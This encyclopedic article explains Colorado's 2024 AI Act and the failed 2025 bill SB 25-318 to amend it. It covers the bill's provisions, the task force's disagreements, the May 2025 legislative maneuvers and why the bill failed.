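# Colorado SB 25-318: the failed 2025 attempt to amend the state's AI Act

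## The 2024 Act and the promise to revise it

Colorado Senate Bill 25-318 was an attempt to amend the state's law on artificial intelligence before that law was due to take effect. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, introduced the bill on April 28, 2025, and had it dropped a week later when business, labor and consumer groups could not agree on it. The law it would have amended, Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act), was the first broad state law in the United States on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The 2024 Act never took effect because lawmakers delayed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it.

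Most of the dispute over the 2025 bill was about specific phrases in the 2024 Act.

### How the Act worked

The Act targeted "algorithmic discrimination". The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another characteristic that state or federal law protects. Most of the Act's duties applied only where a system had a part in a "consequential decision", meaning one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, a financial or lending service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or a legal service.

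A system that made such a decision, or was a "substantial factor" in making it, counted as high-risk. The legislature defined "substantial factor" broadly. It covered any AI-generated output that assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome, whether or not it did so and however much thought a person had added. Suppose an employer's software ranks 300 applicants, and a manager reads the ranking, interviews ten people and hires one. The manager made the decision, but the ranking helped and could have changed the result. The software is therefore high-risk, and the employer has obligations to every Colorado resident on the list, including those the manager did not interview.

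The definition of a high-risk system excluded systems intended for a narrow procedural task. It also excluded a long list of everyday technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and spam filters, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. The list served mainly to reassure people, since only that kind of use could have made these technologies high-risk in the first place.

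The Act divided companies into developers, who build or substantially modify an AI system, and deployers, who use a high-risk one. Both owed consumers a duty of reasonable care against any risk of algorithmic discrimination that they knew about or should have foreseen. This standard, familiar from negligence law, makes a company liable for failing to act as a careful company would have, but not for every bad result.

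Reasonable care is an open-ended standard, and the legislature softened it with a rebuttable presumption. If the attorney general sued a company that had met the Act's specific requirements and any rules the attorney general had written, the court would presume that the company had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Meeting the requirements therefore gave a company considerable protection, though it could still lose if it had ignored a risk it knew about.

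For developers, the checklist was mostly documentation. The Colorado General Assembly required them to give deployers:

- a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and its known harmful ones;
- summaries of the type of data used in training;
- the system's known limitations, including risks of discrimination;
- an account of how the developer had tested the system and reduced those risks;
- instructions on how a person should use and monitor it.

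Developers also had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems. If a developer learned that a system had caused or probably caused algorithmic discrimination, the developer had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer. Developers could withhold trade secrets from all of these disclosures.

Deployers had more duties, starting with a written risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also had to complete a written impact assessment for each high-risk system, covering its purpose, data, performance and risks of discrimination, and repeat it at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. They had to describe their high-risk systems on their websites and notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that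 one had discriminated.

The deployer also had to tell the person affected, before the decision, that it was using a high-risk system and for what purpose. If the decision went against the person, the deployer had to give the principal reasons, including how far the AI contributed and what data it processed. The person could then correct wrong data and appeal to the deployer itself, with human review where technically feasible. Anyone who received an adverse decision could appeal, even without any sign of discrimination.

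Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program, their own impact assessments and the website statement if they met certain conditions. They could not train the system on their own data, had to keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, and had to pass on to consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. They still owed reasonable care and had to provide the notices, explanations and appeals. The Act had no matching exemption for small developers, which mattered a great deal to the state's startups.

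Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so individuals could not sue under it, though they kept any claims they had under other laws. A company had a defense if it found and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. This was narrower than the "right to cure" that business groups later sought, which gives a company a period to fix a violation and avoid liability. Under the Act, the company had to find the violation itself and carried the burden of proof. The attorney general could also write rules to implement the Act. The main duties were to begin on February 1, 2026.

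### "With reservations"

Rodriguez had drafted the bill with a Connecticut state senator, James Maroney, hoping that identical laws in two states would become a model for others. According to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), Connecticut's governor threatened a veto as the Colorado bill neared its final votes, and Rodriguez had to choose between killing the bill and going ahead without Connecticut. Colorado Governor Jared Polis's administration was among those asking for a study group instead, but Rodriguez went ahead. The bill passed the Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22, and cleared the legislature on May 8, 2024, the last day of the session, as Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports.

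Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies before entering politics, signed the Act on May 17 "with reservations". In his signing statement, he criticized its "complex compliance regime" and said a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. He preferred a national law. He also objected in principle that anti-discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one worked by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He asked the legislature to reexamine that approach before 2026. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) quotes his objection at length.

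The objection is only partly right. The definition of algorithmic discrimination does depend on results, but companies owed a duty of care, so a careful company would not have breached it merely because a result was bad. American employment law also already covers some practices that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group. The complaint about complexity is easier to defend, given the list of duties above.

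Polis explained his decision to sign by writing that the guardrails, limitations and long timeline were adequate. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he also told reporters the 2026 start left "ample time for any improvements". In effect, he approved a draft that neither side considered finished. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, objected that people would appeal decisions just because they were adverse, which is a fair reading of the text. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, thought the enforcement provisions were very weak and the small-business exemption far too broad. Scherer nonetheless called the bill "as good as I could hope for", given that it was based on model legislation that, according to Scherer, a human-resources software company had written.

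### The letter of June 2024

The improvements came up sooner than Polis had suggested. About 200 technology executives and investors wrote to the governor to protest, and on June 13, four weeks after the signing, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) answered with an open letter. Phil Weiser was the attorney general, so the signatories were the governor, the only official who could enforce the Act and the senator who had written it. They promised a process to revise the law before it took effect, and named these aims:

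- narrowing the definition of AI systems to the most high-risk ones;
- focusing regulation on developers, and less on smaller companies that use third-party software in the ordinary course of business;
- moving from proactive disclosure to a system in which the attorney general investigates after the fact;
- "making clear" that the consumer's right of appeal meant a right to bring concerns about discrimination to the attorney general;
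- considering other measures to make the state welcoming to new technology, especially for early-stage companies.

They also said they were open to delaying the law so that it could match rules elsewhere.

Some of these changes were substantive. The Act let a rejected applicant appeal to the company and have a human review the decision. A right to complain to the attorney general is different and much weaker, so calling the change a clarification was generous. Dropping proactive disclosure would also have removed much of the Act's protection, since people who never learn that an algorithm was involved have little reason to complain about it. Scherer told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the changes would "completely neuter the law" and that labor and consumer groups would strongly oppose them. Scherer also objected to the timing, because the officials had named their changes before a task force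 with labor and consumer members had met.

Some business complaints were better founded than others. Dan Caruso, an investor who signed the executives' letter, told the same newspaper that a grocery store using AI to scan goods at the till might face new reporting requirements. That seems inconsistent with the Act, because ringing up groceries is not a consequential decision. Eli Wood, the founder of a small software company, had a better case. Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law* (2024) reported Wood's fear that a startup building on someone else's open-source model would be held responsible for bias already in the model. A firm that substantially modified such a model would have counted as a developer under the Act, and the letter's plan to shift more responsibility to developers might not have helped it. Parts of the industry wanted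 repeal rather than revision, and the Consumer Technology Association said it looked forward to working on repeal.

### The task force

A separate statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024), created a 26-seat Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force and required it to report by February 1, 2025. Polis and the leaders of both parties in the legislature made most of the appointments. The task force had seats for four legislators, the attorney general and the state's chief information officer or their designees, and labor, civil liberties, disability, consumer, education and law enforcement groups, as well as developers, deployers, small businesses and academics.

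Rodriguez was chair, and Representative Brianna Titone, a House sponsor of the Act, was vice chair. The business members included Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce; Ruthie Barko of the trade group TechNet; and Luke Swanson of Ibotta, a Denver consumer-app company whose chief executive had signed the protest letter. Scherer, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports and Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado also had seats. The people who later fought over the 2025 bill had therefore already spent months meeting with each other.

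The task force met six times, from August 29, 2024 to January 31, 2025. The autumn meetings were largely presentations from legal scholars, companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM, advocacy groups and state agencies. The two sides set out their demands in December. Mark Champoux presented *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (2024) on behalf of the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Chamber, with the June letter near the front of the slides. The three groups wanted tighter definitions, an opportunity to cure violations and an end to mandatory self-reporting. They also wanted to replace the consumer appeal with a chance to report concerns to the attorney general.

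Consumer and privacy advocates wanted a stronger law instead. In an open letter that month, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 12 other organizations asked for a complete prohibition on algorithmic discrimination, according to EPIC's *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state's AI Act* (2024). At the December hearing, several advocates asked for a right for individuals to sue. The Public Interest Coalition warned the task force against narrowing the definition of "substantial factor" and said that if lawmakers reopened the question of which systems the law covered, its own broader proposals would be up for discussion too.

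The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) appeared in February. It contains no draft amendments. The members recommended further talks and sorted the proposed changes into four groups by how close the parties were to agreement.

**Apparent consensus.** This covered "a handful of relatively minor proposed changes", none of which the members named.

Consensus was achievable with more time on issues where the parties accepted that there was a problem but differed over the fix. These included how to define "consequential decision" more specifically, the lists of exemptions, the documentation that developers give to deployers, and the timing and triggers of impact assessments.

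**Consensus dependent on changes elsewhere in the law.** Here one provision could not move without another:

- The definition of "algorithmic discrimination" depended on what duty companies would have to prevent it. Industry wanted the term to mean a violation of existing anti-discrimination law, which would have shrunk the duty along with the definition.
- The definition of "intentional and substantial modification" might stop mattering if impact assessments came at fixed intervals. (It would still have mattered to someone like Wood, since it also settled who was a developer.)
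- Changes to what companies must tell the attorney general depended on what they would have to tell consumers.
- Changes to the deployer's risk program went together with changes to impact assessments.

**Firm disagreement.** On these issues the members said they were unable to make substantive recommendations:

- the definition of "substantial factor";
- the duty of care, including whether to have one at all;
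- whether to keep, shrink or expand the exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees;
- whether to give companies an opportunity to cure violations before enforcement;
- the trade secret exemptions;
- the consumer's right to appeal;
- the scope of the attorney general's rulemaking and, potentially, the date on which the law would start.

The members wrote that compromise was achievable on "many issues", which may be true by number of topics. But a deal on everything outside the last group would have left the main dispute unresolved, because that group includes which systems the law covers, what companies must do, which companies are exempt and what a rejected applicant can do about the decision.

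The task force's disagreements also seem to have widened at the end. A January 30 draft of the Colorado AI Impact Task Force's *Final Recommendations* (2025) listed trade secrets, the attorney general's rulemaking and the law's timing among the issues where consensus looked achievable. The final version moved all three to firm disagreement. Members had met between the two versions, on January 31, and argued over trade secrets, according to the newsletter Byte Back. Business members feared exposing proprietary information to competitors and foreign adversaries, while public interest members answered that the disclosures served only to show whether a company was obeying the law.

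Rodriguez assured the members at that last hearing that talks would continue and that the legislature would eventually amend the Act. Attorney General Weiser had said in an interview, cited in Privacy Daily's *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025), that his office would write its rules after lawmakers had made their changes. A year before the Act was to take effect, companies had neither a settled statute nor the rules on which their presumption of reasonable care would partly depend.

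## What the 2025 bill would have changed, and how it was dropped

Rodriguez introduced his rewrite on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session was due to end, with Titone as the House sponsor. The 36-page bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), takes a position on every issue on which the task force had listed firm disagreement, though it doesn't always favor the same side. It would have removed companies' general duty of care and let many of them delay the more expensive requirements for years. But it would also have required companies to tell people much more about their software and made it harder for them to excuse a violation.

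### Where the bill loosened the law

In its biggest cut, the bill would have repealed the duty of reasonable care for both developers and deployers. It would also have removed the rebuttable presumption, which depended on that duty. A company that broke civil rights law with an AI system would still have been liable under that law, but under the AI Act it would have been liable only for neglecting a specific task, such as an impact assessment or a notice.

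The bill would also have redefined algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that results in a violation of an existing anti-discrimination law. It named six such laws, including the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act and the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964, and would have removed the 2024 Act's list of protected characteristics, which included limited proficiency in English. Industry had asked the task force for this definition. It is unclear how much the new definition would have changed, because the 2024 definition already covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact.

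Companies would no longer have had to report discrimination they discovered to the attorney general. The attorney general could still have demanded their records, but only with some reason to do so, and companies would have had 90 days to comply. In June 2024, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had promised this shift from proactive disclosure to later investigation.

The bill would have created several exemptions for developers. One was for anyone who released a system with open model weights, meaning that the public could freely copy, use and modify the numerical parameters that determine its output. From January 2027, other developers would have been exempt from the developer duties if they did not promote their system for consequential decisions, or if their contracts stated that the system was not designed for such decisions and that customers must not use it for them. BCLP's *Proposed Amendments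 to the Colorado AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the bill, joins these two conditions with "and", but the bill uses "or". Under the bill's literal wording, a vendor could have advertised a tool for screening tenants and still avoided the duties by putting a disclaimer in its contracts, which is very unlikely to have been the intention.

The bill only partly addressed Eli Wood's complaint, because a startup that modified someone else's open model for use in lending or hiring would still have counted as a developer. Some very young companies would have been excused from part of the documentation. To qualify, a company had to have raised less than $10 million from outside investors, earn less than $5 million in annual revenue and have operated for less than five years. Its systems also could not be used in more than 10,000 consequential decisions a year, a limit that would have fallen to 2,500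 by 2029.

The bill's main relief for deployers was to split the test for when the law applied. It kept "substantial factor" for consumer notices and the statement on the company's website. It applied the requirements for a risk program, impact assessments, data correction and appeals only where the AI output was the "principal basis" of a decision, meaning that the company used it without meaningful human involvement. Involvement was meaningful if a person gave "meaningful consideration" to the available data and had authority to "change or influence" the outcome. The first condition is nearly circular, and the second is weak because an employee who could influence a decision but not reverse it would have satisfied it. BCLP calls the new test "materially narrower" than the old one, which seems right.

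The bill would have narrowed appeals further. A person could have appealed only if the decision rested on incorrect personal data or on unlawful information or inferences, and only if it was neither "time-limited" nor "competitive". A decision was competitive if approving someone else necessarily meant rejecting that person.

An employer that used AI solely to recruit or hire outside candidates would also have been exempt from every deployer duty, including the notices, if it kept to the uses the developer had disclosed and met a few other conditions. The exemption would have covered employers of any size until March 2027. The limit would then have been 500 employees, falling to 250 in April 2029 and 15 in April 2030. The employer in the earlier example, whose software ranked 300 applicants, could therefore have given them no notice for at least the first year. BCLP thought this might be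 the most important amendment in the bill, and it probably was the most important one for job applicants.

Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318* (2025), the legislature's official cost estimate for the bill, projected that the state would also save about $70,000 in the first year because the courts' probation software would no longer count as high-risk.

### Where it tightened the law

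The bill would have required much longer notices. Before each decision, a deployer would have had to name the system and its developer, explain the roles of the software and of people in the decision, and describe which aspects of the person's life the system evaluated (such as finances, health, behavior or location), how it evaluated them and why they mattered. The notice would also have had to give people with disabilities enough information to judge whether they needed an accommodation. After an adverse decision, the deployer would have had 30 days to send a single notice with the main reasons and the categories and sources of data that had counted against the person. A deployer that could not make these disclosures accurately could not have used the system for consequential decisions.

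The bill also defined "adverse" broadly, to cover both refusals and offers on materially worse terms than the best available to a substantial share of the company's customers. A tenant who got the apartment but had to pay an unusually large deposit could therefore have been entitled to an explanation.

The bill would have expanded impact assessments. Besides discrimination, deployers would have had to look for risks to accessibility for pregnant, breastfeeding or disabled people, and for possible violations of consumer protection, labor and privacy law. They would also have had to describe how valid and reliable the system was. But the bill would have dropped the requirement for a new assessment within 90 days of a substantial modification.

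The bill would have replaced several exemptions in the 2024 Act with a narrower one. The Act exempted many systems that a federal agency had approved or that met federal standards, some work under federal contracts, and certain AI recommendations in health care that took effect only if a provider acted on them. The new exemption would have covered systems that federal law required or that a federal agency had specifically approved for making a consequential decision. Companies could still have protected trade secrets, but anyone withholding information would have had to say so, state the legal basis and hand over the rest.

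The bill's biggest change would have been to the affirmative defense for companies that cured their own violations. The 2024 Act set no deadline for the cure, and the bill would have allowed seven days. It would also have removed user feedback from the accepted ways of finding a violation, leaving testing and internal review.

Under the rest of the clause, a company would have had to prove discovery of a curable violation, a cure within seven days, and compliance at all relevant times with both the law and a risk framework. It would also have had to prove that the violation was inadvertent, affected fewer than 1,000 consumers and did not result from negligence, because the bill joins these conditions to the others with "and". BCLP's summary instead offers the defense to businesses that cure a violation within seven days "or" that were otherwise compliant and meet the remaining criteria. The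 bill does not support that reading, and Colorado Legislative Council Staff also treat the final conditions as limits on the defense, not as another route to it. A company that sent a defective notice to 1,200 people and corrected it the same afternoon would therefore have had no defense. Business groups had asked for a right to cure, but the defense in the bill was narrower than the one they already had.

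### Where it deferred the law

The bill would have delayed most duties, and all enforcement, from February 1, 2026 to January 1, 2027. Companies would have had to start giving consumers notices earlier, on May 1, 2026. Because only the attorney general could enforce the law, nobody could have made companies give those notices for the first eight months. It is unclear from the wording whether the attorney general could have taken action in 2027 over notices missed in 2026.

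### A property manager with 300 employees

Suppose a property manager with 300 full-time employees uses AI to score people who apply to rent apartments as their main home. At first, an employee reads each score and the application behind it, and can overrule the software. Later, the company ends this review, and the software's decisions become final.

The reviewer matters a great deal under the bill but makes no difference under the 2024 Act, because the system is high-risk either way and the company is far too large for the small-deployer exemption.

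The bill would also have raised the small-deployer threshold to 500 employees from January 2027, then lowered it to 250 in April 2028 and 100 in April 2029. A deployer below the threshold could have skipped the risk program, correction of data, appeals and the website statement if it met conditions much like those in the 2024 Act. The table shows the property manager's position from January 2027, assuming it meets those conditions.

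| Duty | 2024 Act, with or without a reviewer | 2025 bill, with a reviewer | 2025 bill, without a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Yes | No | No |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No | No |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for an adverse decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk management program | Yes | No | From April 2028 |
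| Website statement | Yes | From April 2028 | From April 2028 |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | No | From April 2028 |
| Appeal | Yes | No | From April 2028, in limited cases |

The drop in the threshold to 100 employees would not have affected this company, which would already have lost its exemption a year earlier. A firm with 150 employees would have lost its exemption when the threshold dropped in April 2029. The count would have included employees worldwide, and if a parent company supplied or paid for the software, it would have included the whole group's employees.

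The impact assessment is the least certain entry in the table. The bill struck impact assessments from the list of duties that small deployers could skip, which suggests that small deployers would have had to complete them. But the section on impact assessments still referred to the small-deployer exemption, so a company could have argued that it was exempt. The dates contained a similar slip. The new size thresholds began in January 2027, but the correction and appeal duties began in May 2026. Under a literal reading, the property manager would have had to offer appeals for eight months and could then have stopped until 2028.

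Suppose that in the summer of 2028, after the company has dropped its reviewer, the software confuses an applicant with someone who has an eviction on record, and the company turns her down. She can appeal because the refusal rested on incorrect personal data, but only while the apartment is still empty. Once the company has let it to someone else, the decision has become competitive and she can no longer appeal. She can still have the record corrected, which may help with her next application.

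The company also had up to 30 days to notify her that she could appeal, and in most rental markets the apartment would be gone by then. Even if it were still available, the exclusion for time-limited decisions might have stopped her from appealing. The exclusion covered any good, service or opportunity with an end date fixed before the decision process began, which plainly includes a listing with a closing date and arguably includes an ordinary twelve-month lease.

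### The hearing on May 5

The Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee took up the bill on Monday, May 5, the last day a new bill could start through the legislature and still finish before adjournment. By then Rodriguez was no longer asking for the rewrite. He handed out Amendment L.017, a "strike below" amendment, which replaces the body of a bill. According to The Colorado Sun (2025), he planned to delay the Act's start from February 1 to April 14, 2026. The next session would open on January 14, so lawmakers would have had three months to agree on changes before the Act began, instead of less than three weeks.

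The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists nine witnesses, none of whom testified in support. Five opposed the bill, four of them speaking for the Colorado Technology Association and one for the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. Three wanted amendments: Barko of TechNet, Nathan Trail of the Information Technology Industry Council and Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, was neutral. The testimony took less than 40 minutes, and no consumer or civil liberties group spoke.

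Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, then offered an amendment, L.014, which the hearing summary does not describe. It failed 3 to 4, with the three Republicans in favor and the four Democrats, including Rodriguez, against. Less than a minute later, Rodriguez moved to postpone his own bill indefinitely, which kills a bill for the session. The motion passed 5 to 2. Republican Larry Liston joined the Democrats in favor, and the other two Republicans, Baisley and Rod Pelton, voted against it. The committee never voted on L.017.

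The governor seems not to have expected this. Polis told The Colorado Sun that afternoon that he had no update on the bill yet. Later that day he sent lawmakers a letter asking them to "take action now" and delay the Act until January 2027. Weiser signed it too, along with Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, US Senator Michael Bennet and US Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen, all Democrats. They wanted the delay to give consumer advocates, businesses and other states time to work on a balanced framework.

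The request came too late for a new bill. To revive Senate Bill 25-318, the Senate would have had to vote on it twice that same day, and it had moved on to other business. The House had finished work at about five o'clock. Anyone who wanted a delay now had to attach it to a bill already moving through the legislature.

### The attempt to use Senate Bill 25-322

Supporters of the delay chose Senate Bill 25-322, a measure on how the attorney general handles requests for evidence in consumer protection lawsuits. It had passed the Senate 35 to 0 on Tuesday, May 6. A Colorado bill can deal only with the subject in its title, and this title already contained the words "consumer protection" and "attorney general". Because the attorney general enforces the 2024 Act as a consumer protection law, supporters thought the delay could fit under that title.

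Representative William Lindstedt moved the amendment, which bears his name in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2025). Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025), a reprinted Denver Post story, also credits him and reports that Representative Shannon Bird, the bill's House sponsor, spoke in support. Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) instead credits Bird.

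Lindstedt's text narrowed the title to the management of consumer protection claims by the attorney general so that the bill could cover the new subject. It then replaced February 1, 2026 with January 1, 2027 almost everywhere in the Act. It left the duties, including reasonable care, nearly unchanged, so it would have postponed the dispute without settling any of it. From February 2026, companies would still have had to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. The amendment also added a disclosure that the system was the "principal basis" for a consequential decision, but did not define the phrase.

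The amended bill had to clear its second reading in the House by midnight, because it still needed final votes on Wednesday, the last day of the session. At about 10:20 p.m., Monica Duran, the House majority leader, won permission to limit debate to an hour. Titone opposed the plan and proposed April 14, 2026 instead, the date Rodriguez had brought to the committee, but her proposal failed.

Representative Yara Zokaie had more success with an amendment that opened the bill to a referendum petition. Under Colorado's usual petition clause, a valid petition suspends a new law until the next general election, in this case November 2026. If one had been filed against the bill, the 2024 Act would have taken effect nine months before voters could decide whether to postpone it.

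The House adopted Lindstedt's amendment and then approved the bill on a voice vote some time after 11:30. Members debate a bill's second reading as a "committee of the whole", meaning the full House sitting as a committee, so the House still had to formally adopt that committee's report. Duran moved to end debate and vote immediately. Her motion failed 30 to 34, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025), so members could still propose changes to the report.

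Zokaie's motion to reverse the bill's approval, set out in the Colorado General Assembly's *Amendment to Report of the Committee of the Whole* (2025), lost 18 to 46. Another change to the report lost 12 to 52 at 11:52 p.m., according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2025). So the delay very probably had the votes to pass, though some members may have been voting to save the bill's original contents. Its supporters lacked a majority for cutting off debate. At least 16 of the members who voted against reversing the bill's approval had also declined to support Duran's motion.

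Titone kept talking until 11:59, when Duran interrupted her to put off the rest of the day's business. House Speaker Julie McCluskie said the next day that running past midnight could have ended the whole session, with more than a dozen bills still waiting for final votes. House Republicans formally protested the way Duran had cut Titone off.

Senate Bill 25-322 failed with the amendment attached, so Weiser got neither the delay he had asked for nor the changes to his office's litigation rules. The legislature adjourned on May 7 with the 2024 Act still due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

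## Why the bill failed: the competing explanations

Everyone involved agrees that the talks broke down, but they blame different people, partly because they read the bill differently. Some of the fullest reporting comes from The Sum & Substance, a site published by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, which was lobbying to amend the bill. The site's editor, Ed Sealover, is a former newspaper reporter and a Chamber vice president. Its quotations are still useful, especially those from the Chamber's opponents, but its descriptions of the rules as onerous are the view of an interested party.

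### The business case against the bill

Seth Sternberg, chief executive of the technology firm Honor and a task force member, called the bill "a last minute, poorly executed patch" that would damage every business in the state, The Colorado Sun reported. When the bill appeared, Bryan Leach of Ibotta told The Colorado Sun that it broke the promises of the June 2024 letter, raised costs for small businesses and should not have been introduced with about a week left in the session. Chris Erickson, co-founder of the Denver investment firm Range Ventures, conceded that small companies would get some relief at first, but pointed out that the exemptions would shrink until fairly small firms had to comply.

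The trade groups had more specific objections. Ruthie Barko of TechNet said the meaning of "substantial factor" was still too unclear, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. TechNet's members had hoped the law would apply only where no person reviewed the decision. The bill did roughly that for impact assessments and appeals but kept the old test for consumer notices, so a company unsure whether its software was a substantial factor would still not have known whether it had to notify consumers. Barko also objected to the seven-day limit for curing a violation. She had a good case, since a week is very little time to find out why a model is discriminating, retrain it and test it.

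Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association, stressed that Colorado was the only state with a law like the AI Act and asked for it to be delayed until the end of 2026. Schools and public colleges told Colorado Politics that they had been left out of the talks (*Colorado Senate introduces bill aimed at fixing 2024 artificial intelligence*, 2025). Rodriguez said they had never brought their concerns to him.

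### The card-fraud objection

Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association raised the most concrete problem at the May 5 hearing. Banks use software to block card payments that look fraudulent, and Waller argued that the bill would make them notify customers about every such decision. Her argument depends on how several definitions fit together in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025):

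1. The bill added "banking transactions" to the services that a consequential decision could concern. Deciding whether a card payment goes through could therefore be a consequential decision.
2. The bill excluded anti-fraud tools from the high-risk category, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Software that blocks payments does just that, so it would lose the exemption.
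3. The bank would then owe the customer a notice before each decision, even if the software went on to approve the payment.
4. If the software blocked the payment, the decision would be "adverse", because the bill used that word for any denial of a service. The bank would have 30 days to send the customer the reasons.

Waller concluded that the bill would cover every transaction on a credit card, debit card or checking account. That overstates the bill's reach, because a decision counted as consequential only if it had a "material legal or similarly significant effect". Blocking a coffee purchase almost certainly would not meet that test, though blocking a rent payment might.

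Two other clauses might have helped the banks, though neither clearly solved the problem. One said that nothing in the law restricted a company's ability to prevent or respond to fraud. A bank could have argued that having to send a notice before each payment would restrict that ability, but the argument would have been harder to make about a letter sent three weeks later. The other clause treated a bank as compliant if its regulators' guidance already required it to audit its AI systems, reduce discrimination and tell customers about the systems and the data they used. The disclosure condition is close to the duty the bankers wanted to avoid.

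Waller had found a real drafting problem, though probably a fixable one. Lawmakers could have exempted the screening of individual payments while still covering a bank that used "fraud" software to close people's accounts. The bill's failure didn't remove the problem, since the 2024 Act already covered any "financial or lending service" without defining the phrase.

### Labor's "90%"

Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO told the committee that "we gave industry 90% of what they wanted", and that this was not enough because technology companies could not agree among themselves on how the state should regulate them. She also argued that lawmakers give up too much power when they make rules in a "Mother, may I?" fashion, by asking companies what they should be allowed to do.

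Rodriguez had used the same figure differently a few days earlier, telling Colorado Politics that a draft covered 90% of what the governor had sought. Neither of them explained how they arrived at 90%. The bill met some of the main business groups' December requests by ending self-reporting, tightening some definitions and narrowing the appeal, but it made the defense for curing a violation harder to use. That is well below 90% of what the groups requested, although this count excludes the bill's largest concession, the repeal of the duty of care.

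The bill also departed from the governor's list. The June 2024 letter included a promise to focus regulation on developers, but the bill exempted many developers and lengthened the notices that deployers had to write.

But Forseth was not the only one who thought industry had done well. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology said industry "got nearly all of the changes it wanted". Vivek Krishnamurthy, a University of Colorado law professor who had served on the task force, told The Colorado Sun that the bill seemed to address all of the business side's concerns. On an initial reading, he saw no win in it for people who wanted more accountability.

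### What consumer and civil rights groups wanted

Krishnamurthy's verdict is too harsh, judging by what those people had asked for. No consumer or civil rights group testified on May 5, but 13 labor, consumer and civil rights organizations had set out their position in the December 2024 letter (Consumer Federation of America, 2024). They wanted impact assessments to test whether a system was valid and whether it might break labor or consumer law, and the bill required both. It also met their requests for fuller notices and the removal of the rebuttable presumption.

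The bill did not give them a ban on discriminatory systems or let consumers and local district attorneys sue. It also cut back some of what they most wanted to keep, including the right to appeal to a person.

These groups neither backed the bill nor campaigned against it, which isn't surprising given such a mixed result. The lobbying records on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025), list Consumer Reports, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the AFL-CIO as "monitoring" the bill. The Colorado Plaintiff Employment Lawyers Association registered against it. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports called it "a quintessential compromise bill", and Scherer thought it "might be the best we can get right now".

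Two months later they were blunter in *What You Need to Know About Colorado's AI Law* (2025), a two-page paper for legislators that Consumer Reports wrote with the AFL-CIO, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the ACLU of Colorado and the workers' rights group Towards Justice. The paper accuses "Big Tech" and venture capital groups of having "moved the goalposts" for over a year, and urges lawmakers to reject any delay and make only narrow changes. Two of the changes it requests, broader impact assessments and the removal of the rebuttable presumption, had been in the bill that died in May.

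The paper gives no example of the business groups shifting their demands. Their public demands in May were much the same as in December. They may have shifted their demands in private, and successive drafts with each side's comments would show whether they did.

### The attorney general and the sponsors

Phil Weiser disagreed with Rodriguez about how to divide duties between developers and deployers. His written testimony to the committee, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025), called the bill "inadequate" and suggested that deployers might only have to disclose their use of AI in consequential decisions, while developers, who know what their products are for, would do the impact assessments. He wanted to exempt startups from those assessments, using the same limits on investment, revenue and age that the bill used for a smaller exemption. If lawmakers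 could not make such changes in the time left, he wanted a one-year delay.

Weiser also had a practical reason, since he would have had to enforce the law and thought that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge". Far more companies use hiring software than make it. But a developer cannot easily assess how a particular landlord or employer will use its product, so moving all the assessments to developers would have left some discrimination undetected.

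Polis blamed lawmakers. His press secretary, Shelby Wieman, said the legislature had neither acted on the principles of the June 2024 letter nor delayed the Act to allow more work on it (Draplin, 2025, *Lawmakers make no revisions to Colorado artificial intelligence law*).

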